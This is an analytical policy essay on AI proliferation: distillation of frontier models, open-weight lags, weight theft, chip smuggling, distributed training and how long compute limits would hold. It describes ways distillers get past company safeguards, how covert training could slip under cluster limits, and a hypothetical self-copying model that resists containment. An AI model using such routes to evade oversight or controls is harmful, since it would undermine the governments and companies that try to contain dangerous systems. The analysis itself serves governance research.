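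The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the benefit. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the February total was between 150 and 400 billion tokens. A third of this would be 8 to 21 times the size of the R1 dataset, not larger "by orders of magnitude", as CNAS concludes. DeepSeek accounted for about 1 percent of the exchanges. If these were of average length, it obtained between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 dataset. Training a 70-billion-parameter model once on the whole February total would take between 0.6 and 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is close to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 for post-training.

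### How much time does a follower gain?

Nobody outside the companies can directly measure how much distillation improves Chinese models. CNAS explains that a proper experiment would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on abstract puzzles, which could be because their developers distilled the skills that are easiest to extract or because they concentrated limited compute on commercially useful skills.

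The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, started from compute instead. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated, partly from the R1 distillation experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead.

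The figure of 13 months depends on how fast algorithms improve. If a follower has a sixteenth of the leader's effective compute, and effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after ln 16 / ln *G* years. Training compute has grown about 4.1× a year. With algorithmic progress of 3× a year, *G* is about 12 and the lead is 13 months. With the 6× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for the frontier, *G* is about 25 and the lead is only ten months. Chinese models are six or seven months behind, so in that case distillation would have to explain only three or four months of catching up.

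In its own report of August 2026, IFP gives different numbers. It puts the American compute advantage at about 10-fold and the actual lead at about eight months, and cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven more. Hindustan Times reports that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. All three estimates imply that distillation cuts the lead roughly in half. That is plausible, but the experimental evidence is thin, and the industry behind the seven-month figure wants the government to act against distillation.

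The gains from distillation also vary by skill and by company. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged" because a laboratory with no training pipeline for a skill can improve enormously by distilling it, while much other distillation is routine processing of existing data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack good data, whereas big technology companies can get data from their own users. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of distillation, which suggests that big companies find it useful too.

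Distillation is only one way to benefit from a competitor's lead. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. A follower can wait a few months and buy the same training data or RL exercises for perhaps a tenth of the price. It can also read about promising techniques, hear about them from researchers, or steal them. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that Chinese companies gain somewhat more than 6.5 months in total.

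Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for others to reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies likewise followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own, and better account security would not have stopped them or the academics.

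### Can companies stop it?

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect attempts at extraction. ChinaTalk reports that, in early results, Anthropic thinks distillers are collecting 90 to 99 percent less data. It also reports that OpenAI's testers, who try to defeat the company's protections, recovered hidden reasoning less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. Anthropic has also begun to charge for requests that its model refuses on suspicion of distillation. It expects all these measures to cost it perhaps 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

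These are the companies' own figures, and they cover the data distillers obtain, not the capability their student models lose. A 90 percent cut to the 180 million messages in the September report would leave 18 million, more than Anthropic's February total. Even a 99 percent cut would leave 1.8 million, over twice the number of examples in the R1 experiment. The remaining messages might be less useful, especially without the reasoning, but a student model may not need many good ones.

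Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Some already buy records of other people's conversations, which is hard for a company to prevent by policing its own accounts. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

ChinaTalk explains that coding skill is particularly hard to protect, because customers have to receive the program and can usually see which actions the model took to write it. A follower can train on both, check the results with software tests, and continue with reinforcement learning. Coding is also among the most worrying skills to spread, because a model that programs well can help build its successor.

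There are some signs that the new safeguards are affecting Chinese companies. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that their lag might grow from between three and six months to about nine, and that DeepSeek was struggling with the loss of visible reasoning. But the American government had tightened access to chips at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of any change comes from the safeguards.

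### How far behind are open-weight models?

Many leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so their lag behind American companies is a rough measure of how soon the public can download a model as capable as the leader's. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours in December 2026, put the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

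According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models comparable on cyber tasks to closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone can download, is probably about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to a joint American and British government assessment cited in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Moonshot claims that the model performs about as well as the best American models.

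These figures differ for several reasons:

- Epoch AI compares countries, while the British institute compares open models with closed ones. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, the second gap would grow even if the first stayed the same.
- A model can be close to the frontier in coding and far behind in something else, so the result depends on the choice of tests.
- Most estimates use release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.
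- A backward-looking estimate asks how old the American model is that the best Chinese model now matches. A forward-looking one asks how long China will take to match today's best American model. The two differ whenever the leader has just made a large jump or the follower has just lost access to chips.

The lag may also be longer for the capabilities that governments worry about most. In August 2026, IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos, whose cyber capabilities had led the American government to restrict its use, by the end of the year. In December, 80,000 Hours still expected such a model "within months". But if recent lags continue, governments have about half a year, and probably less than a year, between a company's release of a dangerous model and the public release of an equivalent one.

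### Why a finished model is hard to contain

Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. They fit on a portable drive and can be transferred in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Running such a model also takes few chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, can hold 1.28 terabytes, just enough for a model of this size. Smaller models need far fewer chips. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, would fit on four H100s at one byte per parameter.

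This is less damaging to the draft than it may seem, because the draft allows people to run existing models, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous. In addition, a small cluster can run only a few copies of a large model at a useful speed. That may be enough to help one person make a weapon, but a project that uses thousands of copies for AI research still needs many chips, which inspectors are more likely to find.

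If a company did build a catastrophically dangerous model, deleting it would not reassure anyone else. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips, and developers routinely save intermediate versions. Even if tamper-proof logs covered every stage, someone might extract the weights by measuring the hardware's physical behaviour, and Barnett points out that the developer would be best placed to do this. A company that had deleted every copy might have no way to prove it, so a rival government could never rule out a hidden one.

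Barnett concludes that once such a model exists, the authorities should monitor the developer's chips and keep watching for leaks. But someone might have copied the model before the surveillance began. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further, but once thousands of people have downloaded a model, recalling it is practically hopeless. A model that could acquire computers and copy itself without human help would be worse still. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have considered extreme responses to that, including electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, but Barnett doubts that even these would be certain to work.

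Theft could make a closed model almost as hard to contain as an open one. IFP believes that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot prevent it. Better protection is possible, and IFP cites RAND's estimate that a secure data centre for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at the scale a large organisation would need. These sums are small compared with the cost of frontier AI, so a government that wanted to contain a few closed models could afford to try.

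### What happens if the leader stops?

Followers have caught up quickly while the leader kept producing new models to copy. If a limit on AI stopped frontier work, followers could distil the last models built before the halt, but after that they would have to make their own discoveries. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models for a similar reason. According to a Chinese news report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and that truly overtaking would be difficult.

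If drafting is worth about six months to Chinese companies, and a slowdown delays each American release by six months, the Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the real gap between them and American companies might hardly change. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes capabilities that China develops with its own compute, talent and data from those it derives from the United States. A halt in America would cut off much of what China derives but leave what it develops itself. Nobody has measured the split reliably, so it is unclear how much Chinese progress would slow.

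Developers can make progress without a stronger model to learn from, though it is harder. American companies reached the frontier without one, and a student model can surpass its teacher through RL on problems that a computer can check. A covert project with enough chips could therefore start from the best model available and improve on it. But it would have to run its own failed experiments, so it would probably advance at closer to the frontier rate than the catch-up rate. Distillation and released models would give the project a better starting point but do less to speed up its progress beyond the old frontier.

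That starting point would depend on what the leading companies had built and how well they guarded it. Their best models might still be unreleased when a halt began, and anyone who stole one would have something new to copy. Open-weight models would remain available either way. Anyone with a copy could use it as a research assistant or to train smaller models, and no company could hide its reasoning or close the user's account. Developers already use open-weight models in training. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data for its Inkling model with other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

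## How widely is the hardware spreading?

Anyone who has copied a leader's model still needs chips to run it, and far more chips to build a better one. Their access to chips depends on how fast prices fall, how many chips exist and where, and how many countries can make them. The number of chips is growing very fast, prices are falling fairly slowly, and the ability to manufacture chips has hardly spread.

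### Cheaper chips

The price-performance of AI chips has historically improved by about 30 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses 37 percent. At that rate, a dollar buys twice as much computing speed after 2.2 years and 23 times as much after ten. This is slow compared with algorithmic progress, which probably cuts the FLOP a follower needs by more than a factor of three every year.

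Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, cost around $500,000 in 2025. If price-performance keeps improving by 37 percent a year, the same computing speed will cost about $100,000 in 2030 and will not fall to $5,000 until about 2040. Customers do not always get these lower prices. In the first months of 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent because demand exceeded supply.

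### The number of chips and where they are

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with a combined speed of about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, since installation takes time. Most of the growth came from higher spending. The largest cloud companies increased their investment by about 70 percent in a year, while performance per dollar improved by 30 percent.

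The expansion has slowed but is still very fast. Epoch AI reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. Broadcom also shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

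A few companies own most of this hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Everyone else, including smaller cloud companies and most of the world's governments, owned the remaining quarter.

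Customs records show a similar distribution of chips. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, leaving about 18 percent elsewhere. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) put the American share at 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent, leaving 10 percent for other countries. But those figures cover the large clusters in the paper's own dataset, so the difference does not prove that chips have spread. If 18 percent of the 2025 stock was outside both countries, that was about 3.6 million H100-equivalents.

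Much of the hardware is also in very large data centres. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that it passed 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. Inspectors can therefore cover a large part of the world's computing power by visiting a small number of sites.

But they would have to visit more than the leading AI companies. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest ran advertising systems, smaller companies' models and many other things, and its owners could quickly switch most of it to other uses. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. A government that wants to know who could train a dangerous model therefore has to track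 chips even when nobody is using them to train one.

### Who can make them?

An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, which are pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply the data. Nvidia and its competitors design the logic. TSMC makes most of the advanced dies in Taiwan using ASML's lithography machines, which print very fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors that focus this light. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A packaging plant then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny connections.

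A country that wants its own supply has to master all of these steps. Barnett thinks a new kind of manufacturing might one day not need such enormous factories, but that this is unlikely to happen soon because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature.

China has made the most determined attempt to replace foreign suppliers, and its progress shows how hard this is. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast at arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output therefore equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and its less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

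Memory is the tightest constraint. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Half will use a slower type of memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smugglers. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China made for it, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

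The other constraint is lithography. American export controls prevent China from buying the most advanced machines, and Chinese replacements probably won't arrive until after 2030. With older machines, China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of logic, but its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic. Epoch AI predicts that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind until at least the end of the decade.

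If China needs more than a decade to replace these suppliers, smaller states are unlikely to manage it, and a private group has practically no chance. A coalition that controlled the existing factories could therefore track almost all new advanced chips for years. It would need China's cooperation, because Huawei's 2026 chip output, though small next to Nvidia's, could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 20 minutes at half of peak speed.

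### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later, and in April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules. But on 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever allowed China to buy (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*).

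*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the resulting rules, which took effect in January. Officials consider each application separately, China may receive no more than half as many chips as American customers, and the exporter has to identify the final users. Some researchers estimate that the rules would let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. But Tang and Tran doubt that American officials can verify what happens to the chips in China.

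Beijing limits the trade too. It has reportedly approved only some imports, sometimes on condition that the buyer also purchases Chinese chips. Nvidia's chief executive said in March 2026 that the company had nevertheless begun preparing to make H200s for China again (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

Chinese companies can also rent time on advanced chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them, which American rules generally permitted as of April 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would bring these rentals under export controls. According to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, the American government extended its licensing rules on 31 May to chips that Chinese-owned companies buy anywhere in the world. That would restrict Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries,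 but not necessarily independent cloud companies that rent to Chinese customers.

Smugglers have supplied China with a large part of the AI chips it could not buy legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock of AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

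The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press reports allege were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers in smuggled chips by the likely sales per dealer. The first gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. These figures are reassuringly close, although the evidence for both probably includes some of the same chips.

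Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, and most of the uncertainty in its estimate comes from this guess. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and courts have not yet established most of the facts. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

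Trade statistics provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), which searched six months of government records for diverted chips, also says its count is almost certainly too low.

A treaty might work better than these controls. Selling smuggled American chips is legal inside China, so smugglers only have to get past foreign governments. If China joined a treaty, its own police would look for the dealers. But China would still have to find the chips that have already arrived and convince the United States that it had found them all.

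### What a home computer can do

A powerful gaming card has 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, which easily fits a 30-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter, or 15 gigabytes. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about half a year when their size isn't restricted, and Alibaba took seven and a half months to match its 72-billion-parameter model with a 30-billion-parameter one. If a developer finishes the large open model before starting on the small one, the two delays add up, and a frontier capability reaches home computers after about 14 months. If it releases both together, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1, the delay may be closer to six months.

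These figures come from benchmarks, and small models tend to gain less from distillation than large ones. The delay is probably longer for the most demanding tasks. Still, a government should not expect a capability to stay off home computers for many years after someone publishes a model that has it.

Training such a model at home is a completely different matter. To produce one token, a model performs about two operations for each parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10^13 operations. Training it on ten trillion tokens takes

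6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

which is thirty billion times as many. A single H100, which is several times as fast as a gaming card, would need 57 years. If price-performance improved by 37 percent a year, it would be about 13 years before a chip of the same price could do the job in one year.

Training also needs more memory, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer has to store the weights, the corrections it is calculating and running averages of earlier corrections. This model would need 480 gigabytes, the memory of fifteen large gaming cards.

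Small amounts of further training are much easier. Training a 7-billion-parameter student model once on the data that DeepSeek used for R1 would take about three days on an H100 and perhaps a few weeks on a gaming card. Home users can therefore run and adapt other people's models, but for now they cannot build comparable ones from scratch.

### Training over ordinary networks

Thousands of people with a few chips each might still train a large model together. The main obstacle is communication between the chips. In ordinary training, groups of chips hold identical copies of the model and process different parts of the data. After each step, they exchange and average their corrections to the weights, then update every copy before they continue.

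Each weight has its own correction, so a model with 72 billion weights has 144 gigabytes of corrections at two bytes each. A data-centre link running at 400 gigabits per second can transfer this in about three seconds. A household connection of 100 megabits per second would need more than three hours, and the chips would be idle for almost all of that time. Training takes many thousands of steps, so this method would be impractical over household connections.

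Researchers have greatly reduced the problem by making the copies communicate less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains its own copy for many steps before sending the accumulated change to the others. If the sites synchronise every 50 steps, they send a fiftieth as much data. They can also compress the changes. One recent project compressed them 146-fold with little loss of quality. Combined with synchronising every 50 steps, that would cut the traffic by a factor of 7,300 and reduce the three hours to an average of under two seconds per step.

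This makes the trained model somewhat worse, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Rahman compares training to walking downhill through a landscape where lower ground means a better model. If two copies go down neighbouring valleys, their average may lie on the hill between them. The loss of quality grows with the number of copies and shrinks as models get larger.

That project, Covenant-72B, is the largest published run of this kind. Its participants trained a 72.7-billion-parameter model over the internet, and it matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 but almost half of the MIRI draft's limit.

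AI companies have a legitimate use for the same techniques, since linking several data centres lets them train a larger model than any one site could power. Rahman cites a study that found it feasible to connect 23 large data centres along 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Inspectors would easily find sites that large, so the danger for a compute limit comes from clusters too small to attract attention.

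### Does this defeat compute limits?

Rahman, who works at MIRI, tested the institute's own draft. He built a simulator, based on published experiments, of a well-funded developer who uses only clusters of up to sixteen H100-equivalents and ordinary internet connections. The simulated developer has about two years, a period that Rahman derives from a formula for the longest training run worth attempting:

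*T* = 1 / (*g*_H + *g*_S + *g*_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and spending. When they are high, a developer who starts a long run will be overtaken by someone who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. At today's rates, *T* is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed hardware progress to 6 percent a year, algorithmic progress to 50 percent and spending growth to 3 percent, *T* would be about two years. Such a slowdown would make long covert runs more attractive, but each extra month would give investigators more time to discover them.

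The simulator gives the following results for the thresholds in the draft and in two existing laws:

| Training compute | Threshold | Cost of the hardware | Compute an ordinary data centre would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

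The first row exceeds its target because the cheapest arrangement has spare capacity. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could pass every existing or proposed threshold without owning a cluster that anyone would have to register. But the last column shows that this becomes very wasteful at large scales. The first column already excludes the computation lost because the copies drift apart, yet an ordinary data centre could match the model in the third row with about a fifth of the compute. The rest is wasted because small clusters can hold only a fairly small model, which the developer has to train on far more data than is efficient.

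The evidence is also much better for the first row than for the last. Covenant-72B has already come within about a factor of two of 10^24 FLOP. But the experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most sixteen copies, and Rahman extrapolates to up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes that the developer has enough good data and that nobody interrupts the work. A covert run slightly above the MIRI draft's limit therefore looks feasible, while one at the scale of GPT-5 remains speculative.

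The draft defines a large cluster only by its speed, which is part of the problem. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them can have more than three times the memory of sixteen H100s and still be exempt. Rahman proposes a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. Anyone whose cluster exceeded either limit would have to register.

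In the simulator, the memory cap reduces the largest model that fits on one unregistered cluster from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. To train an equally good model, the developer needs roughly five times as many clusters and pays about 50 percent more for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The extra cost would not deter a government, but the extra clusters might, because somebody has to buy, install and maintain the equipment at each site, and any of these people could report the project. Ordinary research workstations would stay well below the cap, so it would inconvenience few legitimate users.

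Rahman does not think the cap is enough by itself. He would combine it with a registry of chips, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work, though he thinks most of these would work less well against states than against private groups. Limiting everyone's internet speed would be intolerable, and he expects competent developers to defeat attempts to detect training from network traffic.

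### Share or absolute number?

A government that only wants to stay ahead of its rivals should care mostly about shares of the hardware. If a limit is meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, the absolute number of untracked chips matters more. Barnett points out that governments could track most of the world's hardware and still miss enough for a large training run.

If inspectors had found 99 percent of the 2025 stock, the missing 1 percent would be 200,000 H100-equivalents. Running in one data centre at half of peak speed, these could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than an hour and a half and 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

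In reality, many different people would hold those chips, so the most important number is how many a single project could bring together. One Chinese dealer told the *New York Times* about an order for 2,000 smuggled chips. If they were H100s, the buyer could perform 10^24 FLOP in under six days, but 10^26 FLOP would take about 19 months. Governments would therefore have to find nearly every cluster of a few hundred chips to enforce a limit near 10^24 FLOP, but could enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP with much larger gaps in detection.

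The five big American companies' share of the world's compute rose between early 2024 and the end of 2025, which should make tracking easier, but the amount held by everyone else grew too. The total stock tripled in 2025 alone. Even if everyone else's share was still 37 percent at the start of that year, their holdings grew from about 2.5 million H100-equivalents to 5.8 million by the end of it.

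Barnett expects new chips to be much easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them. If a coalition tracked every new chip from the factory, the number of untracked chips would stop growing and slowly fall as old ones broke down. How many remained would depend mainly on how many had gone missing before tracking began. But better algorithms would let the owners of untracked chips do more with the same hardware every year.

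## How long would a fixed limit hold?

Even if inspectors found every large cluster, better algorithms would eventually make it possible to train a dangerous model on a cluster small enough to be exempt. Calculating how long this would take is simple, but the result depends on figures that nobody knows well.

### A worked example

Assume the following:

1. A dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. This is only a guess, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.
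2. An evader has one cluster of sixteen H100-equivalents, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, and runs it for a year without interruption.
3. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice.
4. The computation needed falls by a constant factor *g* every year. The evader learns each new method immediately, and it works as well in small training runs as in large ones.

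In a year, the cluster performs

16 × 0.4 × 10^15 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

which is about 5,000 times too little. The gap closes after

*t* = ln(5,000) / ln *g*

years. The same formula gives the time until the dangerous model fits under each of the draft's FLOP thresholds:

| Computation needed falls to | What becomes possible | *g* = 1.6 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
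| 10^24 FLOP | The run is no longer banned, but inspectors must approve it | 14.7 years | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP | One unmonitored cluster can start a year-long run | 18 years | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 10^22 FLOP | Nobody has to report the run | 24.5 years | 10.5 years | 5.0 years | 2.8 years |

The case in the first row need not be a disaster, since inspectors could still block a run that was cheap only because of a new method. The case in the second row matters more because the evader doesn't ask for permission.

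The four rates cover the range of published estimates, with 10× a year as the central case for a follower catching up. If nobody has built the dangerous model yet, the frontier estimate of about 6× a year fits better, and at that rate the limit would hold for 4.8 years.

The shorter times are somewhat doubtful. They require a 5,000-fold gain within a few years, whereas experiments by Gundlach and colleagues could account for only about a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. A rate of 10× measured over a year or two may not continue for four years, and some of the gain may appear only in training runs too large for the evader. If progress continues roughly as it has, four to eight years seems a reasonable guess. A halt might also slow progress, which would lengthen every time in the table.

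Errors in the starting figure matter less than errors in *g*. Each factor of ten in the starting figure moves the dates by 4.9 years at 1.6×, 2.1 years at 3×, one year at 10× and about seven months at 60×. If a dangerous model takes only 10^25 FLOP today, one unmonitored cluster is enough after 3.6 years at 3× or 1.7 years at 10×. If it takes 10^29 FLOP, the cluster is enough after 12 years at 3× or 5.7 years at 10×. The assumptions about the chips matter even less. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, which makes the same cluster 2.5 times as productive and brings the date forward by ten months at 3× and five months at 10×.

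A richer evader would not have to wait as long. In Rahman's simulation, a developer who spends $31 million on many small clusters and trains for about two years gets a model that an ordinary data centre could produce with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A model that initially needs 10^27 FLOP would need only that much after 4.6 years if the computation required falls by a factor of 3 each year, or after 2.2 years if it falls by a factor of 10.

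### What cheaper chips change

This calculation leaves out the price of chips because cheaper hardware does not loosen the FLOP thresholds or the cluster limit. Cheaper hardware does help an evader who has a fixed budget and is willing to break the cluster limit. Someone with $500,000 can buy sixteen H100s today and, if price-performance improves by 37 percent a year, a faster cluster every year after that. Multiplying the two rates is the right way to calculate when this buyer can afford the dangerous model. With *g* at 3, the product is about 4.1 and the answer is six years. But the buyer would then own about 107 H100-equivalents, nearly seven times what anyone may hold unmonitored. The model would not fit within the limit until 7.8 years had passed. Treating six years as the life of the limit would assume that inspectors never find an oversized cluster.

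Cheaper chips also let more people take advantage when the limit fails. After 7.8 years, sixteen H100-equivalents would cost about $44,000. If algorithms improve by only 1.6× a year, the limit would last 18 years, but by then the same computing speed would cost less than $2,000, so far more people could afford to evade the limit.

### The shrinking cluster

Governments could keep lowering the cluster limit. In the example, a year-long run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 79,000 H100-equivalents today, so a much smaller cluster poses little danger on its own. If that number falls 3× a year, it reaches about 26,000 after one year, 330 after five and a single H100 after a little more than ten. At 10× a year, it reaches a single H100 in less than five years. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. The number needed would fall to that level after six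 years at 3×, or three at 10×.

The draft's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents therefore starts with a large safety margin, and lowering it would add little time. Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possible revision. Halving the limit would gain seven and a half months at 3× a year and less than four months at 10×. The margin also shrinks while governments negotiate. If the ban at 10^24 FLOP took effect three years after MIRI drafted it, then at 3× a year it would permit models that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the time of drafting.

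Real progress is not this steady. Ho's 2024 study estimated that the Transformer alone cut the operations needed 7.2-fold, which Scher and colleagues count as about two years of progress at once. Average rates already include such inventions, so the main problem is that governments lose warning time. Suppose the dangerous cluster size has fallen to 115 H100-equivalents and progress has been running at 3× a year. A government that monitors every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would think it had nearly two years left to tighten the limit. Another invention that saved as much compute as the Transformer would eliminate that time as soon as developers adopted it.

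### When training compute stops measuring danger

All these dates assume that the FLOP used to train a model are a good guide to what it can do. In an essay written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues that this is becoming less true. If better pre-training were the only change, regulators could keep up by updating their thresholds from time to time. But developers now improve models in several other ways, and nobody knows how to convert these into an equivalent amount of pre-training.

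When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Training models to reason has since produced large gains for little extra computation. OpenAI's o1 model, in its strongest setting, scored 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science and 95 percent on difficult mathematics problems, compared with 48 and 50 percent for GPT-4o. Part of the improvement came from letting the model think for longer before it answered. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than a tenth of the original pre-training compute. If so, the total training FLOP counted under a compute limit would have risen by less than 10 percent.

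The MIRI draft partly covers gains from post-training by setting a separate, lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for it. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent, using about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model, DeepSeek-V3. That pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23, which the draft would have banned. But if reinforcement learning became 3× more efficient each year, the same improvement would fit under the cap in about 20 months.

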